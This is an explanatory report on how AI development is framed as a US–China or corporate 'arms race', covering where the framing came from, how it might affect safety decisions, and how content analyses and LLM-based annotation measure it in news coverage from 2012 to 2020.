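# Arms Race Framing of AI: How It Is Measured and Whether It Affects Safety Decisions

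## What is race framing, and how could it affect a decision about AI safety?

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries or companies that one side will win. The contestants are usually the United States and China. Writers call it an "arms race" when the contest is military or they want it to sound military. Politicians, executives and journalists all use race framing. Since 2017, some researchers have argued that the framing is itself a hazard, because a government or company that believes it is in a race may decide that precautions would slow it down too much.

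The opening paragraph of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which sets out the Trump administration's AI policy, is an example of race framing. The plan begins by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ...". It then argues that the side with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. The paragraph presents dominance as the prize and size as the way to win it, but does not name a rival or define where the race ends. It also does not mention accidents, losing control of the technology, or ways competitors could usefully cooperate.

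The document also covers safety, but later and with less emphasis than the race. The introduction goes on to include a promise to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and there are sections on biosecurity, on testing models and on research into how to understand and control them.

The document opens, before the table of contents, with a quotation from President Trump, who wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is supremacy language, which makes dominance or leadership over others the aim of policy. It often appears with race language, but either can appear alone. For example, a company may describe a race that it only hopes to survive.

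### What a frame does

The word "frame" has a fairly exact meaning in communication research, and this section uses the definition that Entman (1993) proposed in *Framing*. A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient (easier to notice, understand and remember) in a way that promotes a particular reading. Entman listed four functions that a frame can serve, illustrating them with the "cold war" frame that long dominated American foreign news, and the Action Plan's race frame serves all four.

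| Function | Cold war frame | Race frame in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Certain foreign events, such as civil wars | Another country could come to dominate AI |
| Diagnose the cause | Communist rebels | Competitors abroad, and "red tape" at home |
| Make a moral judgement | Atheistic aggression | Victory brings a "golden age"; the Biden administration's AI actions were "dangerous" |
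| Suggest a remedy | US support for the other side | Remove regulation, build data centers, export American AI |

The diagnosis can affect decisions about safety. If a writer partly blames domestic rules for a country falling behind, a safety rule counts as part of the problem before anyone has asked what it prevents.

Entman thought that what a frame leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. His example was the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which the news presented two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. The frame did not include negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so its few advocates got little coverage and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. If the debate about AI is only about the best way to win, joint limits could likewise get little attention.

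To show that wording alone can change a decision, Entman relied mainly on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when it was described as "400 people will die". The outcomes were identical, so only the wording can explain the fifty-point difference.

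Race language is a harder case because "AI development is a race" and "AI development is a shared danger" make different factual claims. Telling an official that a rival is racing makes a claim about the rival, which may be true. If the official then loosens a rule, either the wording or the information may have caused the decision. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced the audience, because readers interpret what they read in light of what they already believe.

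### Four contests with one name

"AI race" can refer to at least four different things, and speakers often slide between them.

In the strict sense, an AI arms race is a competition between militaries to build and field AI-enabled weapons and command systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats this separately from competition between corporations. Even in the strict sense, it may be misleading to speak of a single arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. For that reason, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted many arms races, with a blurred line between civilian and military uses.

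States also compete for economic and technical leadership, meaning that the rest of the world uses their chips, models and standards. Much of the Action Plan concerns this competition. It has no obvious point at which one country wins, and the country in second place still has an AI industry.

The race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) is the version with the highest stakes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use "AGI Racing" for the view that major actors, above all powerful nations, serve their own interest by speeding up to build AGI before competitors can. The urgency depends on the idea that whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. They doubt that winning would let the winner completely dominate the losers.

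Finally, there is ordinary commercial rivalry for customers, investment and prestige, which would continue among American companies even if China had no AI industry. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, discusses a "race avoidance" principle concerned with this rivalry. Under the principle, teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards.

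Officials who mean different things by "race" have supported opposite policies. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI politics, senior Biden officials came to believe there was a race to AGI and concluded that the United States should deny China advanced chips. Several Trump officials doubt that AGI is close. They kept the word "race" but took winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. We therefore learn little about what officials want to do by counting how often they use the word.

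### Where the language came from

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017. That July, China's State Council issued a national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition", called for a "first-mover advantage" and set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. It also acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, high-end chips and talent, and called for efforts to "minimize risk", with a capability to assess and control AI security in place by 2025. American technology and defense circles focused on the 2030 goal. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race.

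Then, on September 1, Vladimir Putin told a meeting of students that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) reported that he also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how, but its headline carried only the prediction about ruling the world. So did the headline of *Fortune*'s article three days later, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017). The headlines are a small example of selection and salience, and the half they selected is the one that lasted. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with the "ruler of the world" line and describes the view behind it as commonplace in the world's capitals. The think tank's earlier article had already objected in September 2018 that mainstream media presented the coming arms race as a face-off between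 the United States and China.

As early as 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* discussed how far American military rhetoric about AI matched American investment.

### The rhetoric and the race as separate dangers

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) turned this observation into a warning about safety. The two Cambridge researchers dated it November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. They assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing ambitions to lead. But they thought the research community had some choice about how to describe the situation, and they looked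 for framings that would encourage collaboration.

Separating the danger of a race from the danger of race rhetoric is useful because each can arise without the other. *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, shows how a race could reduce safety without any rhetoric. Each team gains by finishing first and can move faster by skimping on precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. At that equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger of disaster, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another. Hostile language could plausibly increase enmity, so rhetoric could add to the danger the model describes.

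In the opposite case, the race exists mainly in people's heads. According to CNAS' 2019 article, the chief danger for each country is the perception of a race, a greater danger than falling behind, because it could prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) pointed to a precedent in nuclear competition, where fears of an adversary's lead could be overblown and costly. The writer borrowed the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup poorly matched to a state's actual security situation.

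These are reasons to expect an effect, but they do not measure it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) takes up the Cambridge argument and asserts, again without measuring the effect, that the race makes technical precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The paper also describes an experiment that gives some reason for doubt. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers answered questions about ethical dilemmas at work, and the answers of those who had seen a professional code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not. Evidently, texts about how to behave can fail to change decisions. The analogy is loose, though, because a code of ethics requires people to give something up, whereas a race message gives them a reason to do what commercial pressure already favors.

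### From a phrase to a change in safety

For race language to make AI less safe, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone uses the wording, and it reaches an audience.
2. Members of the public or officials come to believe something they did not believe before, or to give it more weight.
3. A government or company makes a different decision as a result.
4. The decision changes how much harm AI systems cause or risk causing.

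The chain can break at any point. People may hear the phrase and shrug, or accept it and still support strict rules.

A simple calculation shows how beliefs about a race could change a safety decision. Suppose a testing rule lowers the probability of an AI disaster by *p* but, because testing takes time, raises the probability of falling behind a rival by *q*. If *D* is how bad the disaster would be and *L* is how bad falling behind would be, the rule is worth keeping when *p* × *D* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *p* is one percentage point and *q* is ten, a disaster must be more than ten times as bad as falling behind for the rule to be worth keeping. An official who thinks falling behind means losing a share of the world market will keep the rule, but one who thinks it means permanent subjection may not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the extreme version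 of this worry, in which officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Race language can raise an official's estimate of *L* or *q*, and an official who hears nothing about accidents may not consider *p* and *D*. This can happen to a sensible official, and a high estimate of *q* is correct if the rival is close. Much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing concerns the same quantities. They argue that racing adds more catastrophic risk than its supporters admit and that winning would bring less than supporters claim.

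In this report, a safety decision is a choice by a government or company to adopt, weaken, delay or drop a measure meant to reduce harm from AI. One example is President Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Subsidies for data centers are not safety decisions, even when politicians justify them by citing the race. A typical company decision would be a frontier developer, a firm that trains the most capable models, shortening its safety tests because a competitor is about to launch. Decisions in favor of restraint also count, such as Google's withdrawal from Maven, an American military AI project, after employees protested. Hagendorff cautions that fear for the company's reputation may have mattered as well as ethics. Motives are no easier to determine when a company decides against restraint.

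Race framing could also change the reason for keeping a safety measure, even if the measure stays in place. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, raised the possibility that governments acting as if they were in a race would come to treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead. Similarly, a company that keeps a safety test because it helps win customers might drop the test once it stops helping.

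A further difficulty is that officials can give reasons for a decision after making it, as happened with the repeal of the Biden order. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Action Plan, in which his officials presented the repeal as a step toward keeping America's lead, came out in July. Sacks cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that the race was close and the repeal right, but the model came out on the same day as the repeal. Neither justification can have prompted the decision. Older race talk may have prompted it, or the new administration may have disliked the order and found the race a good way to explain the repeal.

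Race framing may also affect safety decisions abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, relayed secondhand, but it is plausible that American wording weakens advocates of caution in China.

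Race framing and the policies it encourages may also reinforce each other. *The "AI Arms Race" is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek. It concludes that claims about a race serve to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which commentators then cite as proof that the race is real. For instance, American export controls led Nvidia to design a weaker chip for China. DeepSeek did well with that chip, and its success became an argument for more controls. Rivalry can therefore look like the cause of alarmed language or its result, depending on whether an observer starts with the controls or the language.

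## How do researchers measure race framing in text?

To study whether race language follows rivalry or feeds it, researchers need to record how often the language appears, where, and who uses it. They do this through content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting features in a defined set of texts, called a corpus. They choose the corpus, define what counts as race framing, label each text by hand or with software, check the labels, and then count. A mistake at any step can produce an apparent trend that isn't in the texts.

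Researchers already make choices when they write a definition of race framing. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) repeats four criteria that Cappella and Jamieson proposed in 1997 for identifying a frame. It must have recognizable ideas and wording, occur commonly in journalism, be easy to distinguish from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher. Race framing can be hard to distinguish from other frames. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorted metaphors into 49 standard types because researchers had been using inconsistent definitions. His *International AI Narratives Research*, a 300,000-word sample of talk about AI in the EU, Britain and the United States, treats "Journey-Race" and "War" as separate frames. "Arms race" seems to belong to both, so two careful studies could report different amounts of race framing in the same speech.

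### Searching for words near "AI"

The simplest method is to search for words that suggest race framing. In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers called race framing the "competition" frame, whether the racers were governments or companies. They looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle", "superiority" or "Sputnik", and counted 1,702 occurrences.

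A keyword search takes little effort, and anyone can repeat this one because the team published its search patterns. The 20-character limit also excludes many articles that mention AI in one paragraph and a trade war in another, but it misses phrases in which the terms are slightly farther apart. In the Action Plan's phrase "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", 32 characters separate "race" from "artificial". A search for "race" with that limit would miss one of the most prominent examples of race framing, although a search that included "dominance" would catch it.

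Two measures describe how well a search works: precision, the share of flagged articles that really contain the frame, and recall, the share of articles containing the frame that the search flags. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 AI articles and found six that contained a frame the search had missed. Six is a lot for frames this rare. The same rate across all 125,567 AI articles would mean about 3,000 missed articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which the search found the competition frame or one of the study's three other frames (killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush). Recall would then be about one half, even if every flagged article really contained a frame. Because this estimate rests on only six misses, recall could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

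A keyword search that misses half the cases every year can still show a trend correctly, but it gets the trend wrong when the vocabulary changes. An article about the "race to AGI", for example, might contain neither "AI" nor "arms race", so the search would miss it.

Another approach adds names to the word list. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, studied 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*. They combined manual analysis with a dictionary (a list of words that stand for each frame) and named-entity recognition (software that picks out the names of people, companies and countries). They found that the American paper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a driver of growth and global influence. Names help a researcher see whether an article concerns China and the United States or Google and Amazon, but they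 don't show the relationship between them. For example, an article about Chinese and American students who enter a programming competition together contains both countries and the race word "competition".

### Human coders and trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, so its users do not have to list every phrase in advance. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, built one under contract to CSET. Annotators at a commercial firm first read about 19,000 documents from Reuters, the defense website *Defense One*, the journal *Foreign Affairs* and the LexisNexis news database. The paper illustrates the labeling rules with examples and counter-examples:

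| Text | Race frame? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A great-power rivalry over "technological supremacy" | Yes | Two or more actors compete, in a discussion of AI |
| The Chinese company iFlyTek "often beats" Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing contests | Yes | Companies compete over AI |
| China is "outpacing" other countries in 5G | Yes | The word implies a race, even though the sentence describes one country's progress |
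| The US-China trade war is making China stronger | No | The conflict is not about AI |
| A company is "under fire" and "besieged" by a US campaign | No | The words describe only one side's actions |

The rules require a discussion of AI and at least two competitors, but the third example counts even though it is about 5G, a mobile-network technology.

To test whether annotators applied the rules consistently, Ghosh and Loustaunau had two people independently label each document in a tenth of the collection. The annotators agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. The article figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because only 942 of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI contained the frame, so someone who always answered "no" would match the labels on 93 percent of them.

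Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 articles:

| | Coder B: race frame | Coder B: no race frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: race frame | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: no race frame | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 94 articles, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.94. Each coder answers "yes" for 7 percent of articles. If they gave those answers at random, both would say "yes" 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the time and both would say "no" 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 of the time. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the two, or about 0.87. Kappa is then:

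κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The kappa of 0.54 describes the coders' agreement better than the 94 percent figure does, because each coder marked seven articles and only four of those were the same. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is reasonably reliable. If the annotators for RheFrameDetect used the label about as often as it appears in the final data, their 97 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76, which is above that threshold.

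The human labels also give a second check on the keyword search. Annotators found the competition frame in 649 of 9,984 LexisNexis articles about AI, or 6.5 percent, while the keyword search found it in 1.4 percent of its own sample. The samples cover slightly different years and may differ in their sources, but the nearly fivefold gap suggests that the search misses much of what people recognize as race framing. The share of news articles with race framing is therefore much less certain than either figure implies.

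The classifiers reproduced the human labels poorly at the level of whole articles. One of the two best-balanced versions had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24. In a collection with 942 framed articles, it would flag about 420 articles, roughly 225 of them correctly, and miss more than 700 framed ones. A version with higher recall but lower precision would find about 630 of the framed articles but also wrongly flag about 3,100 others.

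The best paragraph classifier did much better, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.87, but its test paragraphs came from articles that human coders had already identified as containing the frame. In practice, the software would have to find those articles first, which it does badly.

### Labels from large language models

Researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can follow written coding instructions without thousands of labeled examples. Kunjar and colleagues compared several LLMs with older software and human coders, using American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers defined seven frames and independently labeled 100 articles for each, then discussed their disagreements and coded again. The table shows how well the two people agreed with each other, and how well each model agreed with one researcher's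 final labels. The last column gives the result for "global relations", the frame closest to race framing, which covers debates over whether to cooperate internationally or put national interests first.

| Coder | Agreement | Kappa, all frames | Kappa, global relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, first round | 86% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Humans, second round | 95% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
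| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training | 82% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| DeBERTa, a smaller trained model | 86% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Naïve Bayes, a word-based classifier | 83% | 0.28 | −0.02 |

Only Claude exceeded the humans' first-round kappa, and no model came close to their second-round kappa. The word-based classifier agreed with the researcher 83 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 80 percent, but the classifier's kappa was about half as high because it missed so many of the rarer frames. GPT-OSS and Llama instead reported frames that were absent. At deciding whether an article was mainly about mpox, the word-based classifier reached 0.90 and beat all the LLMs. Software is more reliable at simple tasks, such as removing articles that mention AI once in passing, than at recognizing frames.

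The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they had discussed their disagreements and one of them supplied the answers that counted as correct. Only about ten of the 100 articles contained the global relations frame, so the scores for that frame are noisy. Much stronger models have come out since Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and may have closed some of the gap.

Even with a better model, researchers have no true answer to check its labels against. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) therefore examines whether models agree with people about as much as people agree with one another, and whether models disagree on the same texts that human coders do. If both groups disagree on a sentence, the frame may be poorly defined.

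Even when a model's labels agree well with human labels, they can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several versions of the prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of which were comparisons, such as whether one party's manifestos take a certain position more often than another's. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

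The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Random conclusions would be wrong about 62 percent of the time on this measure, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Frame classification was among the most error-prone tasks, with error rates above 65 percent for some models. Results near the usual threshold for statistical significance were especially unreliable.

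Researchers can also get the answer they want by choosing a particular model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no real difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference in 94 percent of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to about 70 percent. Prompt wording had little effect on the average risk of error, so the danger comes mostly from trying many combinations and reporting only one. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to fix their choices in advance and report the results from every combination they try.

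*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even labels that are 95 percent accurate can bias a result if the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. For example, a study might compare 1,000 American and 1,000 Chinese articles, with race framing in 100 of each. A model labels every American article correctly but mistakes ordinary Chinese talk of "leading the world" for race framing in 45 articles. Its overall accuracy is almost 98 percent, but it finds race framing in 10 percent of American articles and 14.5 percent of Chinese ones, a difference that easily passes a standard significance test. To expose errors like this, the paper recommends labeling the same texts with different models, with different prompts, and several times with the same model and prompt. All the models could still make the same mistake, so a person also has to read a sample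 from each country.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to account for uncertainty in the labels in their later statistics. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels, used alone, produced false differences only about 10 percent of the time, against 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed them with uncorrected model labels. But a small sample misses more of the real differences, which would be a serious problem for race framing. If 7 percent of AI articles contain the frame, a random 100 will include about seven, too few to compare newspapers or years. A researcher would need to label many more, or deliberately choose more articles likely to contain the frame and adjust for that choice afterwards.

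### Close reading

Through close reading, researchers can recognize race framing that uses none of the expected words, such as when a speaker says only that America must not come second. They can also identify what the speaker wants the audience to conclude, as in Liu and Widder's comparison of American and Chinese reactions to DeepSeek. But close reading is slow, and other people may struggle to repeat it because the researcher's reasoning is partly unstated. Kunjar and colleagues pass on a warning about "coder frames", patterns that researchers expected to find and then read into the texts.

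Some studies combine close reading with counting. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) examined American media coverage of China's digital technologies using quantitative content analysis and critical discourse analysis, a close study of how language reflects and supports power. The counts make the argument less dependent on a few striking quotations, although both methods still depend on how the researchers define their categories.

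### Press releases in the "news"

Accurate labels can still mislead if the corpus is not what its name suggests. Imbrie and colleagues' "news media" include PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases. The table below uses their counts and their rounded figures for each source's share of the AI articles, so the last column, calculated from the other two, is approximate.

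| Source | Competition-frame count | Share of all AI articles | Rate of the frame in the source's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 380 | 28% | 1.1% |
| PRWeb | 99 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Business Wire | 30 | 5% | 0.5% |
| *Forbes* | 230 | 6% | 3.1% |
| *The New York Times* | 105 | 3% | 2.8% |

The three press-release services, which organizations pay to distribute their publicity, supply 509 of the 1,702 counts, about 30 percent. These counts may be a useful record of how companies present themselves, but they are poor evidence of how journalists describe AI.

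Removing the press releases would move two common measures in opposite directions. The raw count would fall by 30 percent, but the frame's share of AI articles would rise from 1.4 to roughly 1.7 percent, because the services supply about 43 percent of the AI articles and use the frame less often than other sources do. If the services' part of the database grew or shrank over the years, the measured share would change even if no journalist wrote differently. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the database's sources over time. The database also lacked *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The Verge*, so they advised caution in interpreting the results.

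The table also shows that raw counts and shares can lead to different conclusions. PR Newswire has more than three times as many occurrences as *The New York Times*, but the frame appears in a much larger share of the newspaper's AI coverage. Counts and shares can also move differently over time. In CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), an earlier study of Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, the number of articles with the frame grew after 2012, while its share of AI articles peaked in 2015. A raw count is better for measuring how often readers encounter the frame, but a share is better for judging whether writers have become more inclined to describe AI as a race, because the total amount of writing about AI has grown so much.

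### Who is racing, and who objects to the word

CSET's definition covers both countries and companies, so a count that combines them is a poor measure of fear of China. Companies made up about 56 percent of the organizations that Imbrie and colleagues found in articles with the competition frame, and Google came up most often. American government bodies made up 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent, although an article that said only "China" might not have been counted as naming a government.

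The five passages that Ghosh and Loustaunau chose to illustrate their system show the same problem. None is about rivalry between countries. Three describe commercial competition, such as Amazon being ahead of everyone else, and one promotes a web developer that is "growing its leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The fifth is about a robot contest, and the annotators marked the word "competition" as a race frame even though the passage does not describe AI development as a race. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that future studies separate competition between states from companies' competition for talent, which seems essential for questions about national policy.

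A count can also include texts that reject the frame. CSET cites a 2019 *Foreign Policy* article headlined "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race". Only ten characters separate the two key phrases, so a search for them within 20 characters of each other would count the article as race framing. If skeptics write more as the frame spreads, their objections will make it look more popular than it is. Some critics are hard to classify even by hand. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), argue that the military metaphor distorts how AI develops, but the term they propose instead, "geopolitical innovation race", still describes a race.

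*Mainframes* recorded why each article used the race frame, since a total that ignored purpose would have combined calls to speed up with objections to the frame. It sorted these purposes into motivation, where the writer invokes a race to argue for changing the status quo; explanation, where the writer uses the race to describe the state of the world; and critique of the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, but the share of articles using the frame for motivation or critique was growing. Motivation and critique were both more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion and analysis as well as news, than in Reuters.

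Motivational uses of the race frame are the most obvious ones to study for influence on policy, because they include a demand. Explanatory uses matter too. A news report that treats the race as a plain fact may make the frame more believable precisely because it does not urge anything.

The larger CSET study a year later did not separate the purposes, and Ghosh and Loustaunau left detecting them automatically to future work. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) uses software on a large international collection of news to try to infer each story's implicit point of view from why someone told it. A similar method might distinguish the *Foreign Policy* headline from a call to win the race, but the paper covers AI news in general, so researchers would first have to test the method against human coding of race stories.

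## Has race language become more common in the news?

News outlets almost certainly publish more articles that describe AI as a race than they did in 2012, because they publish far more articles about AI. It is much less clear whether the share of AI articles that use this framing has grown. In the longest series, which covers 2012 to 2020, that share peaked in 2015. Only partial measures exist for the years after 2020. Nobody appears to have published a series that applies one definition of race framing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 up to 2026.

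### More articles but not a larger share, 2012 to 2020

The long series comes from two CSET studies. *Mainframes* covers more than 4,000 articles up to 2019. The share using race language fell after 2015, which CSET interpreted as a sign that reporting had become more sophisticated and diverse. Imbrie and colleagues then found a similar pattern in 125,567 AI articles from a much wider range of outlets, where the competition frame's share peaked in 2015, fell, and then leveled out. The frame occurred 728 times in 2020, the most in any year, but these occurrences made up only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles.

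A record count and a flat share are compatible because the count is the share multiplied by the number of AI articles. If 728 is 1.3 percent of the total, the outlets published about 56,000 AI articles in 2020. Subtracting the 2020 figures from the totals for the whole period gives this comparison:

| | 2012–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per year | about 8,700 | about 56,000 |
| Competition-frame occurrences per year | 122 | 728 |
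| Share of AI articles | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The arms race frame appeared six times as often in 2020 as in an average earlier year, and growth in the number of AI articles accounts for all of the increase.

Some of that growth may reflect changes in the database rather than in news coverage. A few of the outlets that used the frames appear in it only in 2020, although Imbrie and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold either way. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites work by Nguyen and Hekman that found reporting on AI fell after 2018, at least in quality English-language media. Yet nearly half of the AI articles in CSET's nine-year database date from 2020. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the two collections contain very different sources, and CSET's includes many press releases. The figure of 728 is therefore an unreliable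 measure of how much more race language newspaper readers saw.

The falling share is also weak evidence that journalists had become more sophisticated. Many of the articles without a frame were financial reports, or publicity claiming that AI improved some product. If a newspaper runs more stories about technology companies' earnings, the share of its articles that use race framing falls, even if its foreign correspondents write as before.

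Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, two years after the share peaked, so those fears probably don't explain the peak. The frame also includes rivalry between companies. There were fewer AI articles in 2015, so a modest number of stories could move the share. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active that year, and some of their warnings may have mentioned an arms race. The share did not return to its peak once China became the main worry. Stories about countries may have replaced stories about companies without changing the total, but CSET counted them together, so its data can't show whether this happened.

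### Did general outlets converge on the frame?

Imbrie and colleagues compared their two studies and drew a bolder conclusion, that outlets for foreign-policy specialists had become more varied in how they discussed AI while outlets for general readers "appear to have converged" on the competition frame. They suggested that a hardening of specialist debate between 2012 and 2015 might have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a competition.

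Their own numbers give little support to the idea that the language spread from specialists to everyone else. If it had, the share should have peaked later in the general outlets, but it peaked in 2015 in both studies. The two groups of outlets are also not clearly separate, because Reuters, one of the three outlets in the specialist study, is a global news agency.

Competition's share of all occurrences of the study's four frames rose only slightly, from 47 percent in 2012 to 2019 to 50 percent in 2020. Other frames changed more, with killer robots falling from 18 to 7 percent and the economic gold rush rising from 16 to 23 percent. The best case for convergence on the competition frame rests on a comparison with killer robots alone, which were almost as common as competition in 2015 but far less common by 2020.

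Outlets also differed a great deal from one another, as the nine-year totals show:

| Outlet | Occurrences of any of the four frames | Share that were competition | Most common frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico* | 42 | 76% | Competition |
| *Forbes* | 450 | 51% | Competition |
| CNN | 249 | 48% | Competition |
| *The New York Times* | 312 | 34% | Killer robots |
| *Slate* | 28 | 25% | Killer robots |
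| Seeking Alpha, an investment site | 221 | 14% | World without work |

These outlets could have grown more alike toward 2020, but the study does not give yearly figures for each one. To show that they did, researchers would have to track the same outlets over time and find their shares moving closer together.

### Coverage of China

Researchers who select articles about China find much more race framing, as one would expect. One study of American reporting on China's digital technologies combined counts with critical discourse analysis, using 2,106 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers searched for China alongside terms such as "AI", "5G", "big data" and "blockchain", removed irrelevant results by hand, and assigned each article to one of four frames. Competition accounted for 48 percent of articles, threat for 25 percent, confrontation for 22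 percent and cooperation for 5 percent. The *Journal* used the competition frame in 57 percent of its articles, compared with 39 percent in the *Times*.

The 48 percent is not comparable with CSET's 1.3 percent because every article in the study was about China and the coding scheme had no option for an article without a frame. In addition, about four in ten of the competition articles concerned multinational companies competing in the market, which is very different from an arms race.

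The study's stated period is 2016 to 2023, but its yearly tables place all 2,106 articles between 2016 and 2020, so it does not show how coverage changed after ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that "techno-nationalism", roughly the treatment of technology as a matter of national power, became more prevalent in American coverage. About half of the coverage concerned competition, but the researchers do not break the four frames down by year, so their counts do not show whether that frame became more common. Across the two newspapers, 18 percent of articles were negative in tone in 2016, 24 percent in 2017 and 16 percent in 2020. The number of articles rose from 136 in 2016 to 678 in 2019, then fell to 487 in 2020. American readers therefore saw much more about Chinese technology, but the coverage did not become steadily more negative.

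Nguyen and Hekman's study of *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* adds little about the trend because it mainly compares the two newspapers with each other rather than coverage across years. The newspapers differed over risks and conflicts, but both presented AI as versatile and full of potential.

### After ChatGPT

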